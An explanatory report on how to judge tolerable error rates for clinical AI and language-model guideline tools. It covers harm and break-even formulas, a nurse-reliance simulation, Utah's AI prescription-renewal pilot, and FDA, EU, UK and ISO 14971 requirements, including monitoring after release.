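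Waiting for a more accurate AI can also harm patients. Suppose an AI caught 90 of 100 chest pain emergencies, six more than the nurse, and sent no more people to hospital unnecessarily. The Swedish physicians' standard would reject it, and clinics that kept the nurse alone would miss those six additional emergencies. Arvidsson and colleagues acknowledge that even modest accuracy can be valuable if it saves resources or gives more people access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues likewise ask whether a slightly less accurate program would be acceptable if it freed scarce radiologists for harder scans. The answer depends partly on what care patients would otherwise get, and some may get none.

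*AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) makes the related point that people err too. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening in which AI read the mammograms first found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. Blackstone argues that radiologists who want AI only for paperwork are keeping it away from the task where cancers are missed. A trial like this supports using a system far more strongly than an error rate that matches people's on written cases. But this one tested image reading within an organised screening programme, and nobody has shown a comparable benefit for guideline advice from a language model.

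Parity with clinicians is a reasonable starting point if it applies to each serious condition separately and to severe errors. A model could match doctors' overall miss rate by finding more spinal abscesses and missing more heart attacks, which are far more common. A study would need about 1,650 prescriptions without a severe error to show that a model's rate of severe prescribing errors is no higher than the one in 550 that Avery and colleagues found. The prostate comparison had only 44 cases.

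## Calculating how much error is tolerable

A hospital that knows its system's error rate still has to decide whether the resulting harm is acceptable. A first step is to estimate the number of severe events by multiplying four quantities:

$$S=N\times p\times s\times a$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *p* the probability that an answer contains an error, *s* the probability that the error is severe, and *a* the probability that someone acts on a severe error. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers a year, 2% of them contain an error, 10% of those errors are severe, and clinicians act on half of the severe ones. Then 2,000 answers contain an error, 200 contain a severe error, and 100 lead to a severe event.

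A severe event here is one in which someone acts on severely wrong advice or nobody adds a step the advice left out. Like the NOHARM ratings, this definition includes potential harm, so fewer than 100 patients would be injured.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest tolerable error rate for a chosen limit on severe events:

$$p_{\max}=\frac{S_{\max}}{N\,s\,a}$$

If the hospital accepts at most 10 severe events a year, the limit on *p* depends heavily on the other values.

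| Change to the example | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Only 1% of errors are severe | 2% |
| Clinicians act on only 10% of severe errors | 1% |
| Patients use the system alone and act on every severe error | 0.1% |
| The system gives 1,000,000 answers | 0.02% |

The last row shows a flaw in fixed annual limits. A system that answers ten times as many questions may also help ten times as many people, so a limit per 100,000 answers is usually fairer.

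An average across error types can hide which type causes the most harm. Suppose that 160 of the 200 severe errors are omissions, roughly the share in the NOHARM benchmark, and that clinicians correct 90% of the inappropriate recommendations but only 40% of the omissions. Inappropriate recommendations would then cause four severe events a year and omissions would cause 96. Halving the omissions would prevent 48 events a year, while halving the inappropriate recommendations would prevent two.

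The inputs are also uncertain. If *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, *s* from 5% to 20% and *a* from 25% to 100%, the same 100,000 answers could produce between about 13 and 800 severe events.

Two models with the same error rate can differ in how dangerous their errors are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scored hallucinated medical advice by its possible impact if a patient acted on it, and found substantially different risks in models that behaved similarly on the surface. The prompts were stress tests, so the scores do not show how often models would give dangerous advice in actual use. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 both had a failure rate of 7.6% but had different weaknesses. The evidence for that difference is thin. Gemini failed four of 66 evaluations on rare diseases and DeepSeek failed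 six, while Gemini failed seven of 72 evaluations on resisting a misleading first impression and DeepSeek failed five.

### Benefit and the alternative

A count of severe events leaves out the patients whom the system helps and the care they would have received without it. Let *B* be the average benefit of a right answer, *H* the average harm of a wrong one, and *V* the average net benefit of whatever the patient would get instead, with no care counted as zero. The system is worth using if

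$$(1-p)B-pH>V$$

The break-even error rate, at which the system and the alternative are equally good, is therefore

$$p^*=\frac{B-V}{B+H}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, whether it comes from a person or a model. The human error rates in this table are invented.

| Alternative | Its error rate | *V* | Break-even error rate for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No care | – | 0 | 20% |
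| Health worker with brief training | 10% | 0.5 | 10% |
| General practitioner | 4% | 0.8 | 4% |
| Specialist | 1% | 0.95 | 1% |

A model that is wrong 5% of the time would help people who otherwise get no care, and would do better than the health worker. Replacing the specialist with the same model would harm patients on average.

If the model replaces a clinician and its errors do as much damage as the clinician's, the break-even rate equals the clinician's error rate. Parity with clinicians is therefore a special case of the formula. If the model's errors were worse and each subtracted 9 points, it would need an error rate below 2% to improve on the general practitioner.

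When the alternative is no care, the formula resembles a rule that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. As Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, the threshold for treatment is harm/(harm + benefit). Similarly, following a model's advice is worthwhile if the chance that it is right exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is 80% in the example.

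### When the alternative is no care

The 20% in the first row is a serious argument for accepting imperfect systems where doctors are scarce. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that the human right to health might require access to medical AI where evidence indicates it would improve a population's health over the status quo. In *Access before literacy*, Saad and Yudkin (2026) criticise a discussion of health chatbots for assuming that users also have a health system to turn to. Wu and colleagues found that, on the NOHARM cases, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm more often than following any AI system they tested.

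However, the absence of a doctor also raises *H*, because nobody is there to catch a wrong answer. It may lower *B* too, because a patient who cannot see a doctor may also be unable to get the recommended drug or scan. If *H* doubled to 8 and *B* halved to 0.5, the break-even rate would fall from 20% to about 6%.

The model's error rate may be higher too. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* warns that chatbots developed and tested mainly in English and in wealthy settings may be less reliable for the people with the greatest unmet need. A system could therefore pass a test in a well-staffed hospital and fail where the argument for using it seems strongest.

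*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* makes the related objection that access to an unvalidated tool is not access to appropriate care. The break-even formula supports this objection, because nobody can tell whether an unknown error rate is below 20%. But the formula also suggests that validation should compare the tool with the care people actually get, which may be much worse than the care a guideline assumes.

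Utah has made this kind of comparison for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the company should have to obtain each patient's health record before renewing a prescription. It notes that about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider and that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew some prescriptions without full records. The office recommended encouraging access to records without requiring it.

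The memorandum's case is weak where it cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. Easier renewal can help only patients who stop because they cannot get a renewal, not those who forget, cannot afford the drug or dislike its side effects, so we can infer little from the estimate about the size of *B*.

Most of Utah's medical licensing board judged the balance differently. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of objection, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Utah instead expanded its experiment, and four companies had pilots by October, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician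 experiment expands* (2026).

Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription goes out and for the next 1,000 afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The rate at which physicians agree with the AI is tracked, but the draft sets no minimum. If physicians found no severe errors among these 1,250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 in 100,000, by the rule of three.

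### How accurate an AI must be for novice nurses

The harm from wrong advice depends on how often people follow it, and they may follow a more accurate system more readily. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, built a simulation of this. Its main formula multiplies reliance *R*, the probability that a nurse follows the AI, by the probability that the AI is wrong:

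$$\text{Error}=R\,(1-A)$$

Here *A* is the AI's accuracy. Reliance depends on accuracy, on the nurse's experience *E* (years divided by 10) and on the complexity of the task *C* (0 for low, 0.5 for moderate, 1 for high):

$$R=0.471+0.201A-0.20E+0.20C+0.10AE+0.10AC$$

For a novice with no experience on a highly complex task, *E* is 0 and *C* is 1, so *R* becomes 0.671 + 0.301*A*. To find the accuracy at which 10% of decisions are wrong, we solve

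$$(0.671+0.301A)(1-A)=0.10$$

The solution is *A* ≈ 0.894. At that accuracy, the AI is wrong 10.6% of the time and the novice follows it 94% of the time, which gives an error rate of 10%.

Tajima ran 10,000 simulated decisions, with small random variations, for each of 27 combinations of accuracy, experience and complexity. The table shows the extremes of experience and complexity.

| Nurse and task | Errors at 50% accuracy | Errors at 70% accuracy | Errors at 90% accuracy | Accuracy needed for under 10% errors | Accuracy needed for under 20% errors |
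|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, high complexity | 41% | 26% | 9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Novice, low complexity | 29% | 18% | 7% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years' experience, high complexity | 34% | 23% | 8% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| Ten years' experience, low complexity | 21% | 14% | 5% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

Novices rely on the AI more as it becomes more accurate, but not enough to cancel the benefit of fewer errors. On complex tasks, their reliance rises from 82% to 94% as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, while the share of wrong advice falls from 50% to 10%.

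The 89% figure adds little to the 10% target. If nurses followed every recommendation, the AI would need to be 90% accurate, and in this model novices follow nearly all of them. For the same reason, the figure hardly moved when Tajima varied the assumed coefficients widely without reversing their signs, with 90% of the results falling between 86.3% and 90.0%. This stability is therefore not evidence that the model describes nurses well.

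Only two of the coefficients, 0.471 and 0.201, come from data. Tajima fitted them to nine averages from three experiments in which 3,502 lay people, helped by a computer program, predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. The other four are assumptions informed by earlier research, and nobody measured how a nurse's reliance changes with the AI's accuracy.

The speed-dating experiments also measured how often people's answers agreed with the program's, including when they would have given the same answer anyway. The averages combined right and wrong predictions, but the error formula needs the share of *wrong* advice that people follow. That share was about 39% in the wound experiment described earlier, and using it as *R* would lower the required accuracy from 89% to about 74%. Judging photographs of wounds is not a good stand-in for complex nursing decisions either, but the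 difference shows how much the required accuracy depends on *R*.

### What happens when the nurse overrules the AI

The main formula assumes that a nurse who does not follow the AI is always right. Tajima's joint model drops this assumption and adds the nurse's own accuracy, *c*:

$$\text{Error}=R\,(1-A)+(1-R)(1-c)$$

Novices seldom overrule the AI on complex tasks, so this changes little for them. If their own judgement is right only 60% of the time, the AI accuracy needed to keep errors below 10% rises from 89.4% to 91.7%.

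The change matters far more for experienced nurses on simple tasks. In the model, they rely on their own judgement 43% of the time even when the AI is perfect. If that judgement is right 80% of the time, they still make errors in 8.6% of decisions. If it is right 70% of the time or less, no AI can keep errors below 10%. The clinicians in Nairobi who ignored good advice had a similar problem.

Tajima also tested what happens if nurses are good at catching the AI's mistakes. If novices on complex tasks rejected 30% of the wrong advice they would otherwise have followed, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% would fall from 77.9% to 67.3%.

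For yes-or-no decisions, even the joint model may underestimate how accurate the AI needs to be. When the AI is right, a nurse who decides the opposite must be wrong, however good her judgement usually is. If novices agreed with right and wrong advice equally often, at the rates that the reliance formula gives, the AI would need to be about 94% accurate to keep their errors on complex tasks below 10%. The same 10% target could require an accuracy of 74% or 94%, depending on how people respond to wrong advice.

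Tajima presents the thresholds as illustrations, more useful for comparing users and tasks than as exact requirements. The paper concludes that general-purpose models are not ready for autonomous use by novices on complex decisions. Another weakness of this conclusion is that it depends on an assumed accuracy of 50–70%, a range taken from two articles published in 2024. The 10% target is also arbitrary, since it counts a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one.

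### Different limits for different tasks

Suppose a hospital tolerates 10 severe events per 100,000 answers for every task. The first formula then gives very different limits on *p* for different tasks. The shares below are invented.

| Task | Share of errors that are severe | Share of severe errors acted on | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 30% | 50% | 0.07% |
| Telling patients whether they need urgent care (triage) | 10% | 80% | 0.13% |
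| Background reading for a doctor | 1% | 10% | 10% |

A single 1% error limit would be about 15 times too lenient for drug doses and ten times stricter than safety requires for background reading. But a background-reading tool that gets one answer in ten wrong might still waste too much of the doctor's time to be worth using, so the break-even limit could be lower than the safety limit.

Triage also needs two limits because a system can err either by missing an emergency or by sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. If the first error is 49 times as bad as the second, Pauker and Kassirer's rule gives a referral threshold of 1/(1 + 49), or a 2% chance of an emergency. The system should then refer a patient with a 3% chance, although 97 of every 100 such referrals will be unnecessary. A simple accuracy score would count those 97 referrals as errors, so a system that sent all 100 patients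 home would score higher.

A hospital might try to write these priorities into the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this by having four open-weight models classify 768 people as at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompt used one of three wordings to state how many times worse one kind of error was than the other. The models' answers consistently shifted in the right direction as this ratio changed in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a hospital would have to check. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which ChatGPT Health made the more dangerous kind of error, underestimating urgency, in up to 52% of emergencies.

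Several publications propose stricter controls for riskier tasks. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, a study of blood-count reports, recommends limiting models to low-risk, structured tasks and requiring expert review of diagnostic reasoning. *Risk Stratified Governance for Clinical LLM Use* places individual treatment recommendations and telehealth triage in its high-risk tier.

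Numerical limits are harder to find. Azmi, Abdul Jalal and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, set some for a chatbot that explains how to prepare for a colonoscopy. Any critical error suspends the relevant part of the chatbot, while a rate of 1% for major errors or 5% for minor ones triggers correction. These are sensible rules for when to intervene, but the trial is too small to show that a chatbot meets them. It assigns 48 patients to the chatbot, so if the limits apply per patient, a single major error would exceed 1%. Even if no critical errors occurred in those 48 patients, the true rate could still be about 6%.

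The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead proposed limits for individual drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list of drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines, and pass the case to a physician if any answer was yes. Excluding a dangerous drug reduces *s*, and involving a physician before the patient receives a risky one reduces *a*. Neither rule limits *p*, but this approach may be more practical than proving that a model's error rate is extremely low.

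### Harms and benefits to different patients

Both formulas add up effects across patients, but the people an AI harms are often not the people it helps. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives an invented example in which AI helps doctors look for cancer on scans. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. With the AI, doctors find 25 cancers they would have missed and miss 10 they would have found. They find 15 more cancers overall, but 10 patients are worse off because their doctor used the AI.

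The 10 missed cancers may also matter more to the clinic than the 25 extra discoveries. Lehner and Yeo assume that an investigation would trace 80% of the missed cancers to the AI, perhaps followed by a lawsuit, while the AI would get credit for only 1% of the extra discoveries. With their invented values, the AI raises the benefit from diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40, but the clinic's own expected benefit falls to 0.15 once it counts blame and credit. A clinic could therefore reject a system that would help its patients overall. Lehner and Yeo compare this with Cruise's self-driving taxis, which California took off the road after one dragged a pedestrian, although a study had just found them much safer than human drivers.

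One objection to relying on totals is that helping 25 people does nothing for the 10 whose cancers the doctors missed. But rejecting the AI would leave the other 25 with missed cancers, so some patients are harmed either way. If nobody can tell beforehand who will be in which group, each patient has a better chance with the AI and could reasonably choose it.

That reply fails when a hospital can predict which patients will be worse off. Suppose a system answers 90,000 questions about patients whose language it handles well and 10,000 about patients whose language it handles badly. Compared with existing care, severe events fall from 180 to 90 in the first group and rise from 20 to 60 in the second. The total drops from 200 to 150, so the system passes an overall test even though it triples the second group's risk. If the hospital applied the break-even condition to each group separately,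 it would see this and could use the system for the first group while keeping existing care for the second.

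## What regulators and safety standards require

The main rules and guidance in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom set no maximum error or hallucination rate for medical language models, and neither does the World Health Organization (WHO). If a product counts as a medical device, its maker has to define acceptable performance and provide evidence that the product achieves it. If a product doesn't count as a medical device, doctors may start using it before any regulator has looked at its error rate.

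### When guideline software is a device in the United States

A guideline assistant for American doctors can be exempt from medical device law. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and software must meet all four of its legal criteria to qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document.

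| Criterion | Exempt software | A guideline assistant could fail if it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not analyse medical images or signals | Read the patient's scan or heart tracing |
| 2 | Displays or analyses medical information, such as guidelines | Drew on unverified sources |
| 3 | Supports a health professional's decisions | Advised patients directly, or replaced the professional's judgement |
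| 4 | Enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently | Hid its sources, or was meant for urgent decisions |

A list of treatment options meets criterion 3, but a specific instruction does not. However, the FDA's policy is not to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

Urgency can determine whether software counts as a device. The FDA's guidance, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives the example of software that uses a radiologist's report to identify whether a suspected stroke patient should start a specific drug, which is a device. A tool that answers the earlier question about thrombolysis for a leg clot might be exempt, because the doctor has time to read the guideline. The boundary is unclear because the FDA has not defined "time-critical",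 as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

### What a citation has to make possible

Cited guideline passages help with criterion 4, but the FDA also recommends that the software identify the guideline's date or version, describe in plain language how its developers built and validated it, and explain how it applied its logic to the patient. In the FDA's example, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether expected information was missing from the record.

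In its answer about the woman with the leg clot, the system would therefore compare her ten days of symptoms with the 14-day limit and warn that it had no information on recent bleeding. Unlike a bare citation to recommendation 1.6.1, that warning might have prompted the doctor to open her record and find the ulcer.

A citation can also fail to support the claim attached to it, as the test of exact quotations showed. A doctor could discover this by opening the source, but criterion 4 concerns whether the software is intended to make review possible, not how often doctors do it.

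The FDA recognises that automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission. It also reasons that urgency makes the bias worse, which is why software for urgent decisions fails the test. But the bias can occur without an emergency, as the Pakistani trial with written cases showed.

The exemption therefore relies on a safeguard that often fails. If a tool meets the four criteria, the FDA does not review its error rate before release, no matter how many doctors use it.

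### What FDA advisers want to see

The FDA looks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, with requirements that depend on its risk. In a 2024 briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency explained that generative AI makes this difficult. Users can type almost anything, so no developer can test every input. The briefing gives the example of a low-risk app that reports known interactions between herbs and drugs. A generative version might invent an interaction or go beyond its purpose by directing the patient to a different treatment.

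According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee recommended that developers report hallucination rates, error rates and the severity of errors before release. It also wanted results for different populations and a plan for monitoring after release. It did not specify a maximum for any of these rates. It considered clinician training important but not necessarily enough to ensure safety.

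A year later, the committee considered a hypothetical language-model therapist for depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records more concern about using it for moderate to severe depression than for mild symptoms. Members said trials of a version that worked without a clinician might need to show that it performed as well as one with human involvement. This relative standard would be closer to the parity tests discussed earlier than to a fixed error limit.

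### The FDA's 2026 proposals

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a possible new approach in its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail, though the consultancy sells help with FDA submissions and favours lighter testing before release.

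The framework rates each function on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high risk, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. The framework may also rate advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to clinicians, because patients are less able to check it.

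Developers would first run large numbers of test cases, much as medical schools examine students. Several of the ten areas tested matter for guideline systems, including knowledge of current guidelines, false confidence in outdated information, and dosing by weight and kidney function. Developers would test the finished product, so a good score for the underlying model would not be enough. This fits evidence that the same model can perform better or worse depending on how it searches and which documents it uses.

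Clinical testing would follow, ranging from tests on old patient records to a prospective study. One option is shadow deployment, in which the system produces answers during real care but clinicians don't see them. This would show how the system handles real questions without exposing patients to its errors, but not how clinicians respond to its advice.

Developers would set their acceptance criteria before testing. For questions without a single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician. A device that only matches the median clinician would do worse than about half of clinicians. The agency also accepts that an automated judge could score answers if it met the same standards of independence as a human expert.

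Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring or which products are devices, and warns that formal policy may be months or years away. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with competing advice.

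### Europe, the United Kingdom and the WHO

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of criterion 4. Software that only performs a simple search of a guideline library is generally not a device, but software intended to inform decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment usually is. Such software normally falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, collect clinical evidence, and report serious incidents after release.

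The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need a notified body. Developers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, and declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. As adopted in 2024, it applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the amended text for the current date.

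In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under separate rules. Stronger requirements for monitoring devices after release took effect on 16 June 2025. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through the problems of testing new AI products. Its pilot included SmartGuideline, a language-model tool that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines.

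The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two further safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each requires a log of hazards and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital therefore has to consider how the tool will work with its own staff and records, and cannot rely entirely on the manufacturer's assessment.

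The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data, recommends that developers design them to perform well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy and reliability. It also recommends that governments require independent audits after large-scale release, with published results for different groups of users. These recommendations are not legally binding.

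### One wrong dose under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers identify what could go wrong, estimate the risk, reduce it where necessary and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Asgari and colleagues graded errors in consultation notes on the same two dimensions.

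Suppose a guideline system answers 20,000 dosing questions a year about a blood thinner, and doctors must halve the dose for patients with severe kidney disease. The system stores the usual dose in one chunk and the kidney adjustment in the next. If the search retrieves only the first chunk, the answer for one of these patients recommends twice the safe dose. The numbers in this example are invented.

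Of the 20,000 questions, 1,000 concern patients with severe kidney disease, and the system wrongly recommends the full dose in 40 of those answers. Doctors and pharmacists catch three-quarters of the mistakes, so ten patients receive too much, and one of them has a serious bleed as a result.

The standard's guidance separates the chance that a dangerous situation arises, *P₁*, from the chance that it then leads to harm, *P₂*:

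$$P=P_1\times P_2=\frac{10}{20{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

This goes one step further than the earlier formula for severe events, which covered only the steps up to someone acting on the advice. If the manufacturer's policy allows a serious bleed in at most one in 100,000 answers, the risk is five times the limit, and the manufacturer has to reduce it.

ISO 14971 ranks safer design first among risk controls, protective measures second, and warnings and training last. For a safer design, the manufacturer could split guidelines so that each dose stays in the same chunk as its adjustment. As a protective measure, it could add ordinary software that calculates the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function and blocks any answer that gives a different dose.

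| Stage | Wrong answers a year | Patients overdosed a year | Serious bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 40 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 answers |
| Dose and adjustment kept together | 10 | 2.5 | 1 in 80,000 answers |
| Dose calculator added | 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 400,000 answers |

A warning to check kidney function would be cheaper than either change, but it would depend on busy doctors reading and acting on it.

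The manufacturer then has to check that the controls work and have not created new risks. For example, if someone enters the wrong weight, the calculator could block a correct dose and delay treatment. The tests also have to include enough kidney patients. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 error-free answers about such patients to show that the system gives a wrong dose to no more than 0.2% of them. A random sample of 1,500 dosing questions would include only about 75 kidney patients.

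If the remaining risk is above the limit and reducing it further is impractical, the manufacturer can gather evidence that the medical benefits outweigh it. If they do not, the risk is unacceptable. The manufacturer must also judge the device's overall remaining risk, since many small risks can add up, and must keep collecting information after release.

### A fixed limit or a required process

The manufacturer set the one-in-100,000 limit in this example. ISO 14971 requires a policy on acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable level. A competitor could also comply with the standard under a policy that allowed one serious bleed in 50,000 answers. It could then stop after redesigning the chunks, and its product would cause five times as many bleeds as the one with the calculator.

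This is a serious weakness, because a stricter limit costs the company money, while patients suffer the harm from a looser one. The FDA's idea of setting acceptance criteria before testing would stop a developer from relaxing them after disappointing results, but not from choosing lax criteria at the start. Review by the FDA or a notified body helps, though reviewers without a common benchmark may accept different limits for similar products.

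Regulators have good reasons not to set a single limit on error rates. A system's error rate depends on the unit counted, and the tolerable rate depends on the task. Developers could also meet a limit by testing on easy questions, or by building systems that give vague answers with few checkable claims.

Numerical limits work better where everyone measures the same thing. The international standard for home blood glucose meters, ISO 15197, requires at least 95% of readings to fall within a set margin of a laboratory result. Medical advice can't be checked against a laboratory result, and experts often disagree about the right answer.

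Regulators could still standardise much more. For a narrow task such as dosing one group of drugs, a regulator could specify the test cases, the severity scale and the unit of counting, then set a maximum rate of severe errors. The FDA paper raises the possibility of shared benchmarks, which Innolitics welcomes because they would make products comparable. Some of the test cases would have to stay secret, because developers might tune their systems to a public test. This approach seems more useful than setting one limit for all medical AI or letting each company design its own test.

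Responsibility is also in dispute. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. In 2024, the FDA's advisers preferred that manufacturers, health systems and clinicians share responsibility. A developer can test the calculator in the dosing example, but only the hospital can find out whether its pharmacists catch three-quarters of the mistakes.

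### Monitoring after release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, including those that appear when an outside company updates the underlying model. However, some patients would be exposed to errors before the developer found them.

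One proposed method is to repeat the original tests periodically. This is fast and could detect a harmful model update before it affects many patients. But the answer key needs updating when guidelines change. If NICE changed a threshold and the answer key still had the old one, a system using the new guideline would lose marks and one using the old guideline would pass.

Independent clinicians can also review a sample of real answers. This should reveal common problems, but it is weak at finding rare ones. If the rate of severe errors tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, clinicians reviewing 200 answers a month would still have about a 55% chance of finding no severe errors in any given month. Reviewing more answers about high-risk drugs and vulnerable patients would help, as would automatic checks on every dose.

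User reports are useful but incomplete. RAPS says that the FDA's advisers in 2024 considered it essential to have a central database where users could report errors, including hallucinations. The advisers also discussed tracking how often clinicians correct a device's output. But users may not notice bad advice, as in the Nigerian study, and a correction doesn't always mean the device was wrong, because clinicians also reject good advice, as they did in Nairobi. Omissions are especially likely to go unreported because a doctor has to know what is missing to report them.

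Monitoring also has to lead to action. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring the performance of AI devices in use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. A developer could agree before release, for example, to suspend dosing answers after one confirmed severe overdose. Without an agreed trigger, the developer could keep collecting evidence of a problem while the product stayed in use.
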